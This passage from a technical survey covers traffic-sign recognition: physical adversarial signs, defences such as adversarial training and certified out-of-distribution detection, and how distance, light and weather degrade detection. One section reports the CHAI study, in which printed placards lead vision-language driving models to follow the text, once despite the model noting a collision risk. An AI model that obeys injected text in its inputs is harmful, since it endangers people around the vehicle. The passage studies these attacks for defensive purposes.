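The best-known altered signs come from Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*. They wanted a classifier to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They covered the sign with a poster that looked like a faded stop sign, or added stickers resembling graffiti or abstract art. They had full access to the classifiers they attacked. The main one distinguished 17 kinds of American sign with 91 per cent accuracy.

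They first photographed the altered signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at 5 to 40 feet. The classifier read the poster and the abstract-art version as "speed limit 45" in all 15 photographs, and the graffiti version in 10. They then drove towards the signs at up to 20 mph, filming, and tested every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in all 37 frames with the poster and in 28 of 33 with the abstract art. A second classifier, trained on GTSRB with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, read the abstract-art sign as "speed limit 80" in 28 of 32 frames. A frame counted as a success only if the classifier could read an unaltered sign under the same conditions, so the classifier's ordinary errors didn't inflate the results.

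The researchers cropped the sign out of each frame before classifying it, so the experiment didn't test whether a detector would find the sign. A reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), tested this with YOLO and Faster R-CNN, two widely used detectors. Both found all the altered signs, about as reliably as they found real stop signs. Both did worse on small signs, especially YOLO.

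The reply showed that changes computed for a classifier of cropped signs didn't carry over to these detectors, but it left open whether changes computed for a detector would work. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues computed changes for a newer version of YOLO. They filmed the altered stop sign while approaching it from 30 feet and counted the frames in which the detector reported no stop sign. They then tested signs altered in the same way on Faster R-CNN, which they hadn't used to compute the changes.

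| Altered stop sign | Frames missed by YOLO v2 | Frames missed by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

Within a year, detectors could be fooled too, though Faster R-CNN still found the stickered sign in four out of five outdoor frames. These figures are less strict than those from 2017 because every missed frame counts as a success for the attack, and Eykholt and colleagues don't report how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign in the same places.

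They also made stickers that YOLO v2 detected as stop signs when placed on an office wall and a cupboard. Across several videos filmed from within 10 feet, this happened in 25 to 79 per cent of frames. They called the result preliminary. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) had the same two aims, hiding real stop signs and creating false ones, and also measured success as a share of video frames.

### DARTS and the altered logos

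In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered logos and blank signs as well as real traffic signs. Their system looked for circles in the frame and passed each one to a classifier trained on the 43 GTSRB classes. The classifier was 98.5 per cent accurate but had no class for objects that aren't signs.

The researchers first tested the classifier on ordinary logos, using 100 versions of each with different brightness, size and viewing angle. Its answer varied from version to version, and its average confidence was low. A high confidence threshold, or a tracker that requires several matching frames, would reject such logos. The classifier consistently gave the altered logos the label the researchers had chosen, with high confidence, so neither filter would work against them. However, the sample was only seven logos, and the Tenkaippin photographs show that an unaltered logo can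 also get through a car's filters.

The researchers made 140 altered logos by pairing each of the seven logos with 20 target signs. The classifier identified 85.7 per cent of them as the target sign when they were tested as image files, and 65.1 per cent under simulated changes of light, size and angle. Altered pictures of real signs succeeded less often, at 54.3 per cent as image files and 36.7 per cent under the simulated changes.

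For the road test, Sitawarin and colleagues picked two designs of each kind that had done well in the simulation. They printed them 30 inches wide, put them on a pole and drove towards them at 16 km/h from about 25 metres away. The success rate is the share of frames in which the classifier gave the target answer, counting only frames in which the detector found a sign. They also ran the videos through a second classifier that they hadn't used to make the designs.

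| Starting picture | Road test, original classifier (mean of 2 designs) | Image files, second classifier (all designs) | Road test, second classifier (best design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic sign | 92.8% | 7.1% | 96.7% |
| Logo | 52.5% | 14.3% | 32.7% |
| Blank sign | 96.5% | 3.3% | 97.7% |

The last two columns measure different things. Only 3.3 per cent of all the blank-sign designs fooled the second classifier as image files, while the 97.7 per cent figure comes from one successful design on one road. The high figure matters for security because an attacker needs only one design that works, but it doesn't mean that most such designs would fool an unfamiliar system.

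*DARTS* also includes pictures behind a ridged plastic lens that show different signs from different heights, so a driver might see one sign while the camera captures another. In indoor photographs of three such pictures, the classifier correctly identified the sign visible from each height. Training against adversarial examples would not help here, since the classifier is already reading the image it receives correctly.

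### Attacks on sign recognition from late 2025

Two recent studies have the same two aims but use newer tools. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) altered real signs only around the edge, leaving the number or symbol untouched so that people would be less likely to notice. They tested four classifiers on 265 pictures of Chinese signs that all four had named correctly before the signs were altered. The attack's highest success rate against each classifier ranged from 80.1 to 92.0 per cent.

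These figures come from image files and from attacks with full access to the classifier. The researchers also photographed printed versions with a phone and report that the effect held at various distances and angles. But they cropped those photographs before classification, so they did not test whether a detector would still find and recognise the sign, which is the question the 2017 reply raised.

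*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors with DiffSign, a method that uses an image generator to make pictures that look like advertisements or street art but that a detector identifies as a sign. Of 121 people asked about such pictures, 21 per cent thought they saw a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for pictures of ordinary signs. Only 41 per cent thought the DiffSign pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many of the pictures probably still looked odd.

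The researchers printed the pictures as 60-centimetre posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. Across all tests, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3 per cent of frames. In a separate test, two production cars also displayed false signs.

DiffSign's pictures also worked on detectors that hadn't been used to make them. Ma and colleagues pasted false stop signs into 1,000 street and indoor scenes and ran eight detectors on them. DiffSign's signs succeeded in 82.7 per cent of cases on average, and in 42.0 per cent on the most resistant detector. The pictures from *Seeing isn't Believing* succeeded in 98.6 per cent of cases on the detector they were made for, but in no more than 20.4 per cent on any other.

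One likely reason is that the older pictures depend on details of one model, whereas the newer ones contain features that many detectors associate with stop signs. A second experiment, in which the researchers told the image generator to leave out one feature of the stop sign at a time, supports this. Removing the word reduced people's recognition of the sign the most, to 19 per cent, but the detector still reported a stop sign in 82 per cent of cases. Removing the octagonal shape reduced the detector's rate the most, to 62 per cent, while 35 per cent of people recognised the sign. Each version had only three pictures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

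If this explanation is right, DiffSign pictures are partly ordinary look-alikes, and training on them as hard negatives might help. Ma and colleagues tested other defences. NutNet, which looks for suspicious regions in the image, lowered the attack's success rate to 44 per cent, but the detector then found only 4 per cent of real signs. With the more cautious NAPGuard, the detector found 97 per cent of real signs, but the attack still succeeded 83 per cent of the time.

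The researchers suggest making detectors pay more attention to the words on a sign. This would make them more likely to miss a stop sign whose word is hidden, as with the wordless octagons in the three-feature detector.

### When a driving model obeys a placard

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model to decide what the car should do. These models can read any text in view, including text that has no authority over the driver. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a placard could change the model's decision. The attacker in these experiments can't touch the car or its software, but knows the model's task and instructions and can test placards on the model beforehand.

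The driving test used DriveLM, a system that gives the model pictures from six cameras and a series of questions about the scene. The model then returns an action such as "brake" or "turn left". In the main example, the car has stopped at a crossing while people walk in front of it. The researchers added the placards digitally and tried two models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5.

They also ran a small-scale physical test indoors with a miniature robot car. Another robot blocked its path, so the right answer was to stop. The researchers put a printed placard on or beside the other robot, photographed the scene in different positions and lighting, and asked the model what to do. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first row covers street images that were not used to design the placards.

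| Test | GPT-4o, without and with placard | InternVL2.5, without and with placard |
|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new street images | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Miniature car, placard on the other robot | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Miniature car, placard beside it | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

GPT-4o was easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. In the driving test, InternVL2.5 gave the wrong answer a third of the time even without a placard, so its error rate with one overstates the placard's effect, which was 18 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently. The driving tests used simulated attacks and the physical tests used a miniature car, so the figures don't show how often a full-size car would follow a placard in traffic.

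In one answer about the miniature car, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but recommended it anyway because the placard suggested it was safe. Placards in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in the driving test, so filtering out only English commands would not be enough.

The model reads the placard correctly but wrongly treats it as an instruction to follow, which is a different mistake from reading a logo as a stop sign. A road worker's handheld "stop" board is a real instruction, so telling the model to ignore all text outside official signs would go too far. The model has to judge who is giving the instruction and whether following it would be safe.

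*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, lists CHAI among several attacks of this kind. PINA (2026) uses misleading text against navigation agents and has results only from simulation. TRAP (2026) uses printed patches to disrupt a robot model's reasoning, and its developers also tested it physically. These attacks target robots more generally, so they add little evidence about traffic signs.

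### Adversarial training

The main training defence against computed changes is adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises the loss on each image as it is. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss that any permitted change to the image can cause:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here, x is a training image, y its correct label, f_θ the model with weights θ, and ℓ the loss. The change δ can alter each brightness value by at most ε. At each step, the training program searches for a change that makes the loss as large as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

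In the simple detector above, a permitted change of 0.02 can lower any raw score by up to 6.1. A real sign's score could fall from 6 (99.8 per cent confidence) to −0.1 (46 per cent). Shrinking the detector's weights, especially those on features that each contribute little, can reduce this drop. But thousands of these weak features together may help the detector recognise signs in ordinary images, so losing them can lower its accuracy.

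Sitawarin and colleagues trained their sign classifier with equal weight on original and altered signs, allowing changes of up to 0.3. This classifier was 96.4 per cent accurate on the validation images, while the original classifier was 98.5 per cent accurate on the test images. Because the image sets differ, the drop of about two percentage points is approximate.

In return, adversarial training cut the success rate of attacks on image files of real signs from 54.3 to 2.5 per cent, and of attacks using altered logos from 85.7 to 11.4 per cent. The logo attacks still succeeded more than four times as often, probably because the training had protected images close to those of real signs, while the logo attacks started from different images.

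These results cover only the attacks tested, so a low attack success rate doesn't rule out a better attack. The training estimated the worst change with a quick, single-step search, and a slower search may find a worse one.

### ACET and GOOD

The same idea works for negatives. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain about a non-sign, but only about the exact image in the training set. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proposed in 2019, asks for low confidence on every image near it as well. For a negative image x, it adds the penalty

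max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ln( max over c of p_c(x + δ) ),

where p_c is the confidence in class c. The training program looks for the small change that makes the classifier most confident in any sign, then lowers that confidence. For a restaurant logo, the training would cover the logo and slightly altered versions of it.

ACET makes attacks harder but gives no guarantee, because its search can miss the change that raises the classifier's confidence most. GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), which Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein published in 2020, replaces the search with a calculation. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take, calculates the range of possible outputs from the network's first layer, and continues layer by layer. This gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence under any permitted change, which training then lowers.

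If training has lowered a logo's raw score in the simple detector to −9, changing each value by up to 0.02 can't raise the score above −9 + 6.1 = −2.9, so the confidence can't exceed about 5 per cent. In a deep network, the calculated ranges grow wider than necessary at each layer. The limit is still valid, but it may be far above the highest confidence an attacker could cause.

Bitterwolf and colleagues reported that their guarantees reduced accuracy on the known classes only slightly, unlike similar guarantees that the correct class will keep the highest score. But if the classifier must have low confidence everywhere around a negative that resembles a known class, it may also lose confidence in real members of that class. GOOD can therefore apply the guarantee only to the easier negatives and use ordinary training on the rest. For a sign classifier, the negatives without the guarantee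 would probably include many of the look-alikes that matter most.

If a real sign and a negative example differ by no more than 2ε in any brightness value, no classifier can be confident about every picture within ε of the sign and unconfident about every picture within ε of the negative. The picture halfway between them is within ε of both, so it would need both high and low confidence. A tightly cropped stop sign on a billboard can be almost identical to a real one, so no classifier could give both guarantees in that case.

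A limit on pixel changes doesn't cover a new logo either. Where one logo is red and another is white, the green and blue values differ by almost 1, far more than the 0.3 that Sitawarin and colleagues allowed. Even moving the same logo sideways by one pixel can change the values along its edges by that much. GOOD can calculate an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for a new logo once somebody supplies the picture, but it doesn't guarantee that this limit will be low.

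Allowing larger changes doesn't solve this. With ε = 0.5, a plain grey picture is within the permitted distance of every image, so it would have to be classified both as every sign and as not a sign. The permitted change has to stay small enough to keep signs and non-signs apart, so most new logos will fall outside it. The developer still has to find those logos and add them to the training set as negatives.

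## How distance, angle, light and weather change reliability

A detector that distinguishes stop signs from restaurant logos in clear, close pictures can still confuse them at dusk or from 60 metres. Distance, angle, light and weather obscure some features of a sign before others, and look-alikes often share the features that remain visible.

### Fewer pixels

An object is f × W / d pixels wide in the image, where W is its real width, d is its distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The table is based on a focal length of 1,200 pixels and letter strokes a fifth as thick as the letters are high.

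| Distance | Sign, 0.75 m wide | Letters, 0.25 m high | Letter strokes, 0.05 m thick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 15 pixels | 5 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 40 m | 22.5 pixels | 7.5 pixels | 1.5 pixels |
| 20 m | 45 pixels | 15 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 10 m | 90 pixels | 30 pixels | 6 pixels |

At 60 metres the word STOP is barely readable. The letter S has three horizontal strokes separated by two gaps, so it needs at least five rows of pixels, and the rows have to line up with the strokes. Usually they don't, and the white letters blend with the surrounding red into a pale band. The camera then records a red shape with a pale stripe across the middle, which could also be a no-entry sign or the Tenkaippin logo.

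Colour and rough outline remain visible from farther away because they extend over the whole sign, but the finer details of the outline disappear early. The corners of an octagon 15 pixels wide stick out only 0.6 pixels beyond a circle of the same width, so at 60 metres a stop sign is hard to tell from a round badge, while a triangle is still easy to tell from both. A detector that relies on the word will miss the sign there, as the three-feature detector did after training on wordless octagons. To report signs from 60 metres, a detector has to use colour and rough outline, which many logos share.

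Size doesn't help much in telling a real stop sign from a printed one in a single frame, because the camera can't separate size from distance. A stop sign printed three metres wide on a billboard 240 metres away measures 15 pixels across, the same as a real 75-centimetre sign 60 metres away.

In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) ran the same detector on the same pictures at two resolutions, limiting the longer side to 4,000 pixels and then to 2,048. At the lower limit, average precision fell from 73.0 to 52.3 per cent for small signs, which cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, but rose slightly, from 93.6 to 94.7, for signs larger than 96 by 96 pixels. Halving an image's width and height in pixels shrinks a sign as much as doubling its distance, so a detector with a good overall score can still be unreliable at the distance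 where the car would first need it. The test somewhat understates the effect, because pictures already below the lower limit didn't change.

Some systems don't try to read signs that appear very small in the image. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a recogniser that discards any detection below a set size because the image is too poor to classify. It was tested in real rain and low light. Discarding small detections also removes distant look-alikes, but it delays the recognition of real signs.

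### An oblique view

Turning a sign away from the camera by an angle θ multiplies its width in the image by cos θ and leaves its height unchanged. At 60 degrees the width halves, so at 20 metres the sign is 22.5 pixels wide instead of 45, and each letter of STOP is about 4.5 pixels wide instead of 9. The octagon looks narrow and upright. The same effect can create a look-alike, since an oval logo twice as wide as it is high looks round from 60 degrees.

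Drivers rarely see signs meant for them at an angle as steep as 60 degrees. Suppose a sign faces oncoming drivers from four metres to the side of the camera's path. At 20 metres the angle is 11 degrees, which makes the sign look only 2 per cent narrower. The angle reaches 60 degrees when the sign is 2.3 metres ahead, and by then it is outside most forward cameras' field of view. If a camera sees a sign at 60 degrees, either something has knocked the sign round or it faces traffic on another road. Training on strongly angled signs helps the detector find more signs, but many of the extra ones won't apply to the driver.

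### Light, blur, fog and snow

Too much light can erase the word and the colour of a stop sign, even at close range. Suppose the sensor records brightness from 0 to 1. The sign's red background measures 0.6 in red and 0.1 in green and blue, and its white letters measure 0.8 in all three. With eight times as much light, the letters reach the maximum of 1 in all three colours, and the background becomes 1, 0.8 and 0.8, a pale pink. With ten times as much, the letters and background are both pure white, and no later processing can recover the word.

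At night, a car's headlights can make a nearby road sign far brighter than the dark road for which the camera has set its exposure, because the sign's surface reflects light back towards its source. A restaurant's sign doesn't have this kind of surface, but it is often lit from inside, so brightness doesn't reliably distinguish the two.

Too little light makes the picture noisy. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons on average, its count varies by about 100, or 1 per cent, from one exposure to the next. At an average of 100 photons, the count varies by about 10, or 10 per cent. Software can brighten a dark picture, but it brightens the noise as well. Keeping the shutter open longer collects more light but adds motion blur.

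An object beside the road moves across the image at f × X × v / d² pixels per second, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, X is the object's distance to the side, v is the car's speed and d is the object's distance ahead. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels and a car travelling at 90 km/h, a sign four metres to the side moves at 300 pixels per second when it is 20 metres ahead. An exposure of 1/100 of a second smears the sign over 3 pixels, as much as the thickness of a letter's stroke, and an exposure of 1/30 of a second smears it over 10. At 60 metres the sign moves at only 33 pixels per second, but a bump in the road can still blur it. If the camera tilts by 5 degrees per second, the whole picture shifts by about 3.5 pixels in 1/30 of a second, however far away the sign is.

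Fog reduces a sign's contrast by mixing the sign's light with light scattered by the air. Meteorologists define visibility, V, as roughly the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, so the fraction left at distance d is 0.05^(d/V). With a visibility of 100 metres, a sign keeps 55 per cent of its contrast at 20 metres but only 17 per cent at 60 metres, where it also covers fewer pixels.

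A raindrop on the lens or windscreen blurs one part of the image, but signs move across the image as the car drives, so a sign hidden in one frame may be clear in another. Snow stuck to a sign hides the same part of the sign in every frame. It can also cover the red and leave the outline visible, so a detector that depends on colour will miss a sign that a person still recognises by its shape.

### Artificial weather on real video

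The most systematic tests added artificial weather to real footage and changed nothing else in the picture, as in the matched pairs for testing a single cue.

In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) trained seven simple classifiers, including a small neural network, on 7,292 clean cropped signs of 14 types. They tested them on 3,334 signs under each of twelve conditions, at five strengths. At full strength, blur and overexposure lowered accuracy by at least 27 per cent for every classifier. For several classifiers, rain caused most of its loss of accuracy at the weakest setting, because the raindrops already covered much of the sign. A simulated video fault that displaced parts of the picture lowered accuracy more than any weather condition did.

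Darkening the images lowered accuracy by a few per cent at most, because the classifiers rescaled every image to a standard brightness before classifying it. Rescaling easily undoes a filter that only multiplies brightness values by a fraction. Images taken at night also have noise, glare and longer exposures, so this test is weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform after dark.

Detection is harder to test because the system also has to find the signs. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and colleagues, 2019) describes CURE-TSD, a collection of 1.72 million frames from 49 Belgian video clips, 49 clips from a game engine, and altered copies of both. The best entry in a 2017 competition on this collection had a precision of 55 per cent and a recall of 32 per cent. All four leading entries did worse on smaller signs. Under the most severe conditions,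 on average, their precision fell by 17 percentage points and their recall by 28.

Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019), in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, analysed the two best entries on the Belgian clips alone. Even on unaltered video, the first found only 29 per cent of the signs, with a precision of 35 per cent, and the second found only 7 per cent, with a precision of 65 per cent. The table shows how much of its recall each entry lost when the video was altered.

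| Added condition | Recall lost by the first algorithm | Recall lost by the second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 100% | 35% |
| Haze | 100% | 2% |
| Snow | 87% | 14% |
| Dirty lens | 87% | 8% |
| Overexposure | 98% | 66% |
| Darkening | 52% | 0% |
| Gaussian blur | 89% | 6% gain |
| Colour removed | 100% | 10% |
| Striped shadow | 21% | 17% |

The second algorithm detected few signs to begin with, probably the largest and clearest ones, which makes it look far more robust. Its gain under blur is well under one extra sign in a hundred.

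The first algorithm found no signs once the colour was removed, and Temel and colleagues conclude that it relied heavily on colour. A recall of exactly zero could also have a simpler cause, a single badly trained detector, because the algorithm first predicts which condition an image shows and then uses a detector trained for that condition.

With a dirty lens, the first algorithm's precision dropped from 35 to 10 per cent because it detected far fewer real signs, even though it also made a third fewer false reports. Per 1,000 real signs, it made 290 true and about 540 false reports on clean video, compared with 40 true and about 360 false reports with the dirty lens. To measure how weather affects the rate at which a system mistakes look-alikes for signs, a tester would have to count false reports per kilometre on roads with known look-alikes.

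Heavy snow can leave a vision system with almost nothing to detect. *DFR-TSD* (2020), which tests a later system on the same collection, notes that signs lose almost all of their shape and colour under the heaviest artificial snow.

The artificial weather in CURE-TSD is fairly crude. The shadows are regular vertical stripes, and the designers positioned the haze by hand in each frame. They also applied the filters to finished video, so the camera never had to adjust its exposure to the rain or the darkness. The results are useful for comparing how two algorithms respond to the same change, but not for predicting how often a car will miss a sign in a real storm, especially as the detectors date from 2017.

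### Real nights on Indian roads

Newer work uses real nighttime photographs. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (Mishra and Lone, 2025) introduces INTSD, a set of 11,016 images from six districts in India. About 10,000 show night scenes, and 4,000 of those contain no signs. The cameras were smartphones and an action camera that cost about 60 dollars.

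INTSD has 41 classes, four of which exist to catch common confusions. These four cover advertisements (the largest class in the set, with 4,204 examples), damaged or covered signs, signs that nobody could identify, and roadworks and similar warnings. A model that uses INTSD is therefore trained on many labelled look-alikes in the dark.

Mishra and Lone tested whether daytime training is enough. They used two systems: YOLO-TS, a published sign detector, and their own LENS-Net, which adjusts each picture's brightness and sharpness before detection. They trained each system in three ways on eight sign classes that INTSD shares with an earlier set of Indian daytime images, then tested it on INTSD. The mixed training set had equal numbers of day and night images, so that the night images wouldn't outnumber the day images.

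| Training images | YOLO-TS, mAP@50 | LENS-Net, mAP@50 | YOLO-TS, accuracy on cropped signs | LENS-Net, accuracy on cropped signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day only | 5.3% | 5.9% | 71.8% | 83.7% |
| Day and night | 91.8% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 89.0% |
| Night only | 92.1% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 93.0% |

The detectors trained on daytime images failed almost completely at finding signs at night. The classifiers still identified most of the night-time signs correctly when given cropped images. A benchmark of cropped signs, such as GTSRB, would not have revealed most of this failure.

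Darkness probably explains only part of the 5 per cent score. The daytime training images came from another project, with different cameras and roads, and either difference could also have lowered the score. INTSD includes 1,012 daytime pictures from the same routes as its night pictures. Testing the day-trained detectors on those would show how much of the loss comes from the change of camera and place.

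The scores above 90 per cent may be too high. Mishra and Lone took one frame per second from their videos, so the same physical sign may appear in both the training and the test images. They also discarded frames in which glare or blur made every sign unreadable. Ertler and colleagues left out extremely blurred and overexposed pictures, so neither dataset tests performance in the worst conditions.

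On the complete INTSD benchmark, LENS-Net reached an mAP@50 of 94.5 per cent, compared with 90.1 per cent for YOLOv8, the detector it is based on. Part of the gain may come from LENS-Net's brightness adjustment and part from its training on artificially noisy and blurred copies of images.

### Which extra images help

Developers can add variety by collecting more pictures, altering existing ones or generating new ones. An altered picture helps only if its label is still correct and it adds something new to the training data.

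In *CURE-TSR*, Temel and colleagues added different kinds of altered images to the same 7,292 training signs and retested the classifiers under the artificial conditions. Adding randomly flipped images lowered accuracy by 6.78 per cent. This is unsurprising, since flipping turns a "no left turn" sign into "no right turn" without changing its label.

Another experiment tested two sets of extra training pictures with artificial weather, each containing 3,080 images and covering the same eleven conditions. Accuracy fell by 0.45 per cent with the first set, which was made from 20 signs of each type that were already in the training data. The second set came from a game engine and showed 220 different views of each sign type. It raised average accuracy for all seven classifiers, by between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent, so the benefit seems to come from the new angles, contrast and lighting. The second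 set helped even with haze, which it didn't contain, perhaps because haze looks a bit like a mixture of blur and overexposure.

In this experiment, the same software generated the weather in both the test images and the added training images. A classifier could therefore learn to handle that software's rain and still fail in real rain.

Geometric changes to an image imitate real conditions most reliably. Shrinking a sharp picture by averaging its pixels closely reproduces what a camera records from further away, at least in clear air, and a perspective transform reproduces an oblique view of a flat sign. Colour changes need more care. A small shift towards orange imitates street lighting, but a large shift in hue can turn a red sign blue, which changes its meaning in most countries.

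Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images*, built entire training sets by pasting official drawings of signs onto photographs unrelated to traffic. Their program varied the brightness, rotated each drawing in three dimensions, resized it, matched it to the brightness of the background, added noise, softened the edges and blurred the result. On large datasets, a detector trained only on these pictures came close to one trained on real street images. For two of the datasets, a detector trained on real images needed tens of thousands of them to match the one trained on the artificial pictures.

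A detector trained this way could still mistake look-alikes for signs, though. To avoid treating unlabelled signs as background, Tabelini and colleagues excluded photographs that contained vehicles, traffic lights or stop signs. This also removed most street scenes, and therefore most billboards and restaurant fronts. Every pasted object was a sign, so the detector could also learn to respond to traces of the pasting. A developer could fix both problems by pasting logos into the pictures in the same way and labelling them as negatives.

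Image generators can turn a daytime picture into a night scene and keep the sign's label. This takes little effort, but the generator has to learn how headlights, reflections and sensor noise change a sign's appearance. Mishra and Lone, citing earlier studies, write that generated night images often contain unrealistic details, and that a model's score on them doesn't accurately reflect its performance on real ones. A fair comparison would add real night images to one training set and the same number of generated ones to another, then test both detectors on real night images.

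### When darkness predicts a sign

Using more varied pictures of signs can make a detector worse if the negatives don't vary in the same way. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pictures of signs by day, 1,000 of signs at night and 1,000 of look-alikes, all taken by day. Half of the daytime pictures show signs, but all of the nighttime ones do, so the detector can learn to treat darkness itself as evidence of a sign.

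Suppose a red logo has features that are ten times as likely to occur in a look-alike as in a sign. The daytime training images contain equal numbers of both, so the odds that the logo is a sign are 1 to 10, a confidence of 0.09. If the night-time training images contained 1,000 signs and only one look-alike, the odds at night would start at 1,000 to 1. The same features would lower them only to 100 to 1, giving the model a confidence of 0.99 that the logo is a sign.

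If the training and test sets both lack night-time pictures without signs, testing would not reveal false alarms at night. A model that was perfect by day and called everything a sign at night would answer every test picture correctly. Adding more night-time signs to the training set would improve recall in the dark but make the false alarms worse.

The remedy is to keep the proportion of signs the same under every condition. The following grid also has 3,000 pictures.

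| Condition | Signs, near | Signs, far | Look-alikes, near | Look-alikes, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Dry night | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Rainy day | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rainy night | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The rows can contain different numbers of pictures, so the developer doesn't need as many rainy nights as dry days. But signs make up half of the pictures in every row and at each distance, so the system can't identify a sign from rain, darkness or apparent size alone. Pictures of plain background should follow the same pattern.

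A model can also use other properties of the pictures to tell signs from look-alikes. If a developer films signs with a car's camera but downloads logos from the web, the two sets will differ in sharpness or file compression. The safest way to avoid this is to collect signs and look-alikes with the same cameras on the same drives.

Hard negative mining can unbalance a training set that was balanced across conditions. If the developer runs the detector only on daytime footage, every new negative will be a daytime picture. Mining should therefore cover each condition separately. The daytime results show where the confusing objects are, so somebody can film the same restaurants after dark. If only 20 night-time look-alikes are available for 200 night-time signs, the developer can give each look-alike ten times the weight in training. This restores the proportions, but the model may memorise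 those 20 objects.

Some look-alikes exist only under certain conditions. The low yellow moon that one Tesla mistook for a traffic light appears mainly at night, and a neon logo may cause errors only when it is lit. A developer who darkens daytime photographs of look-alikes to simulate night will miss both.

INTSD partly closes the gap by including advertisements and 4,000 night scenes without signs. However, the five parts Mishra and Lone split the data into for training and testing total 6,004 images, exactly the number that contain signs. The main scores therefore don't measure false alarms at night on roads without signs.

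### Rare combinations

A complete grid of conditions quickly becomes too large to fill. Four kinds of weather, four distances, three levels of light and three angles make 144 combinations. With 43 sign classes, the grid has 6,192 cells, and at 30 pictures per cell a developer would need 185,760 pictures of signs alone.

The developer can reduce the work by covering every pair of conditions instead of every combination. Sixteen well-chosen combinations out of the 144 include every pair, such as each distance with each kind of weather and each angle with each level of light. This finds failures that need only two conditions, such as when a detector works in rain and in darkness but not in both at once.

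Testing conditions in pairs can miss problems that appear only when three combine. At 60 metres the letters on a stop sign are 5 pixels high, which a good classifier might just be able to recognise. The fog described earlier would also remove five sixths of their contrast, and image noise at night might hide the rest. Conditions can also combine to create look-alikes. A wet road at night reflects lit logos and traffic lights, which wouldn't happen in daytime rain or on a dry night. The CURE-TSD videos add only one condition at a time, so they can't show these combined effects.

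Cells with few examples also give uncertain results. If a detector makes no mistakes on 30 look-alikes in the rain at night, its true error rate could still be as high as 10 per cent, by the same rule that applied to the 300 German test frames. The developer should spend most of the effort on combinations where an error would be dangerous, and report those cells separately, because an overall average of 50 rainy nights and 400 dry days would mostly reflect the dry days.

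### Other countries

Signs and their look-alikes differ between countries, and the light and weather often do too. Even signs with the same meaning can look different. To cover this variation in the Mapillary dataset, Ertler and colleagues aimed to take 20 per cent of the pictures each from North America, Europe and Asia, 15 per cent each from South America and Oceania, and 10 per cent from Africa. Within each country they sampled evenly across the map to include both rural roads and cities, and kept the pictures far apart so that the same sign wouldn't recur. The pictures come from cameras made by more than 200 manufacturers.

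Training first on the varied Mapillary signs seems to help detectors on other datasets. A detector trained on the Mapillary signs and then on a set of Chinese street images reached an average precision of 97.6 per cent on the Chinese signs, compared with 91.3 per cent for one trained first on general photographs. It also needed half as many rounds of training on the Chinese images. On a second set of street scenes, from around the world, training first on Mapillary raised the score from 64.0 to 68.3 per cent. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from geographical variety, because an equally large set of signs from a single country might have helped too.

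The system that works best in one country may not work best in another. LENS-Net had the best detector on the Indian night images, but on CNTSSS, a set of night images from China, its detector scored 69.2 per cent, while YOLO-TS scored 76.5. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this problem with TS-1M, a large global dataset for diagnosing where recognition fails, including on rare types of sign.

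Negative examples need the same geographical spread as the signs. Ertler and colleagues label car stickers, reflections and other things that only look like signs as "dummy", so a developer can pick out look-alikes from many countries. But their selection favoured images in which an existing detector had found at least one sign, so look-alikes on streets without signs are probably under-represented. The most troublesome look-alikes may also be local. Images of European roads may not include a Tenkaippin logo, and adding Japanese signs to the training set without Japanese shopfronts would train the detector to treat anything red and round in a Japanese street as a sign.

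## From single frames to a car on the road

A car films a roadside object for several seconds, and the detector can mistake a look-alike for a sign or correctly reject it in each frame. Whether the driver sees a false sign depends on how the system combines the results from those frames. With the same detector, a car could report a false sign for most look-alikes under one rule and for almost none under another.

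### Combining the frames

The tracker links detections of the same object by predicting where each object should appear in the next frame and matching new detections to those predictions. A detection that matches no prediction starts a new track. The system then has a series of classifications for each object and needs a rule for combining them into one decision.

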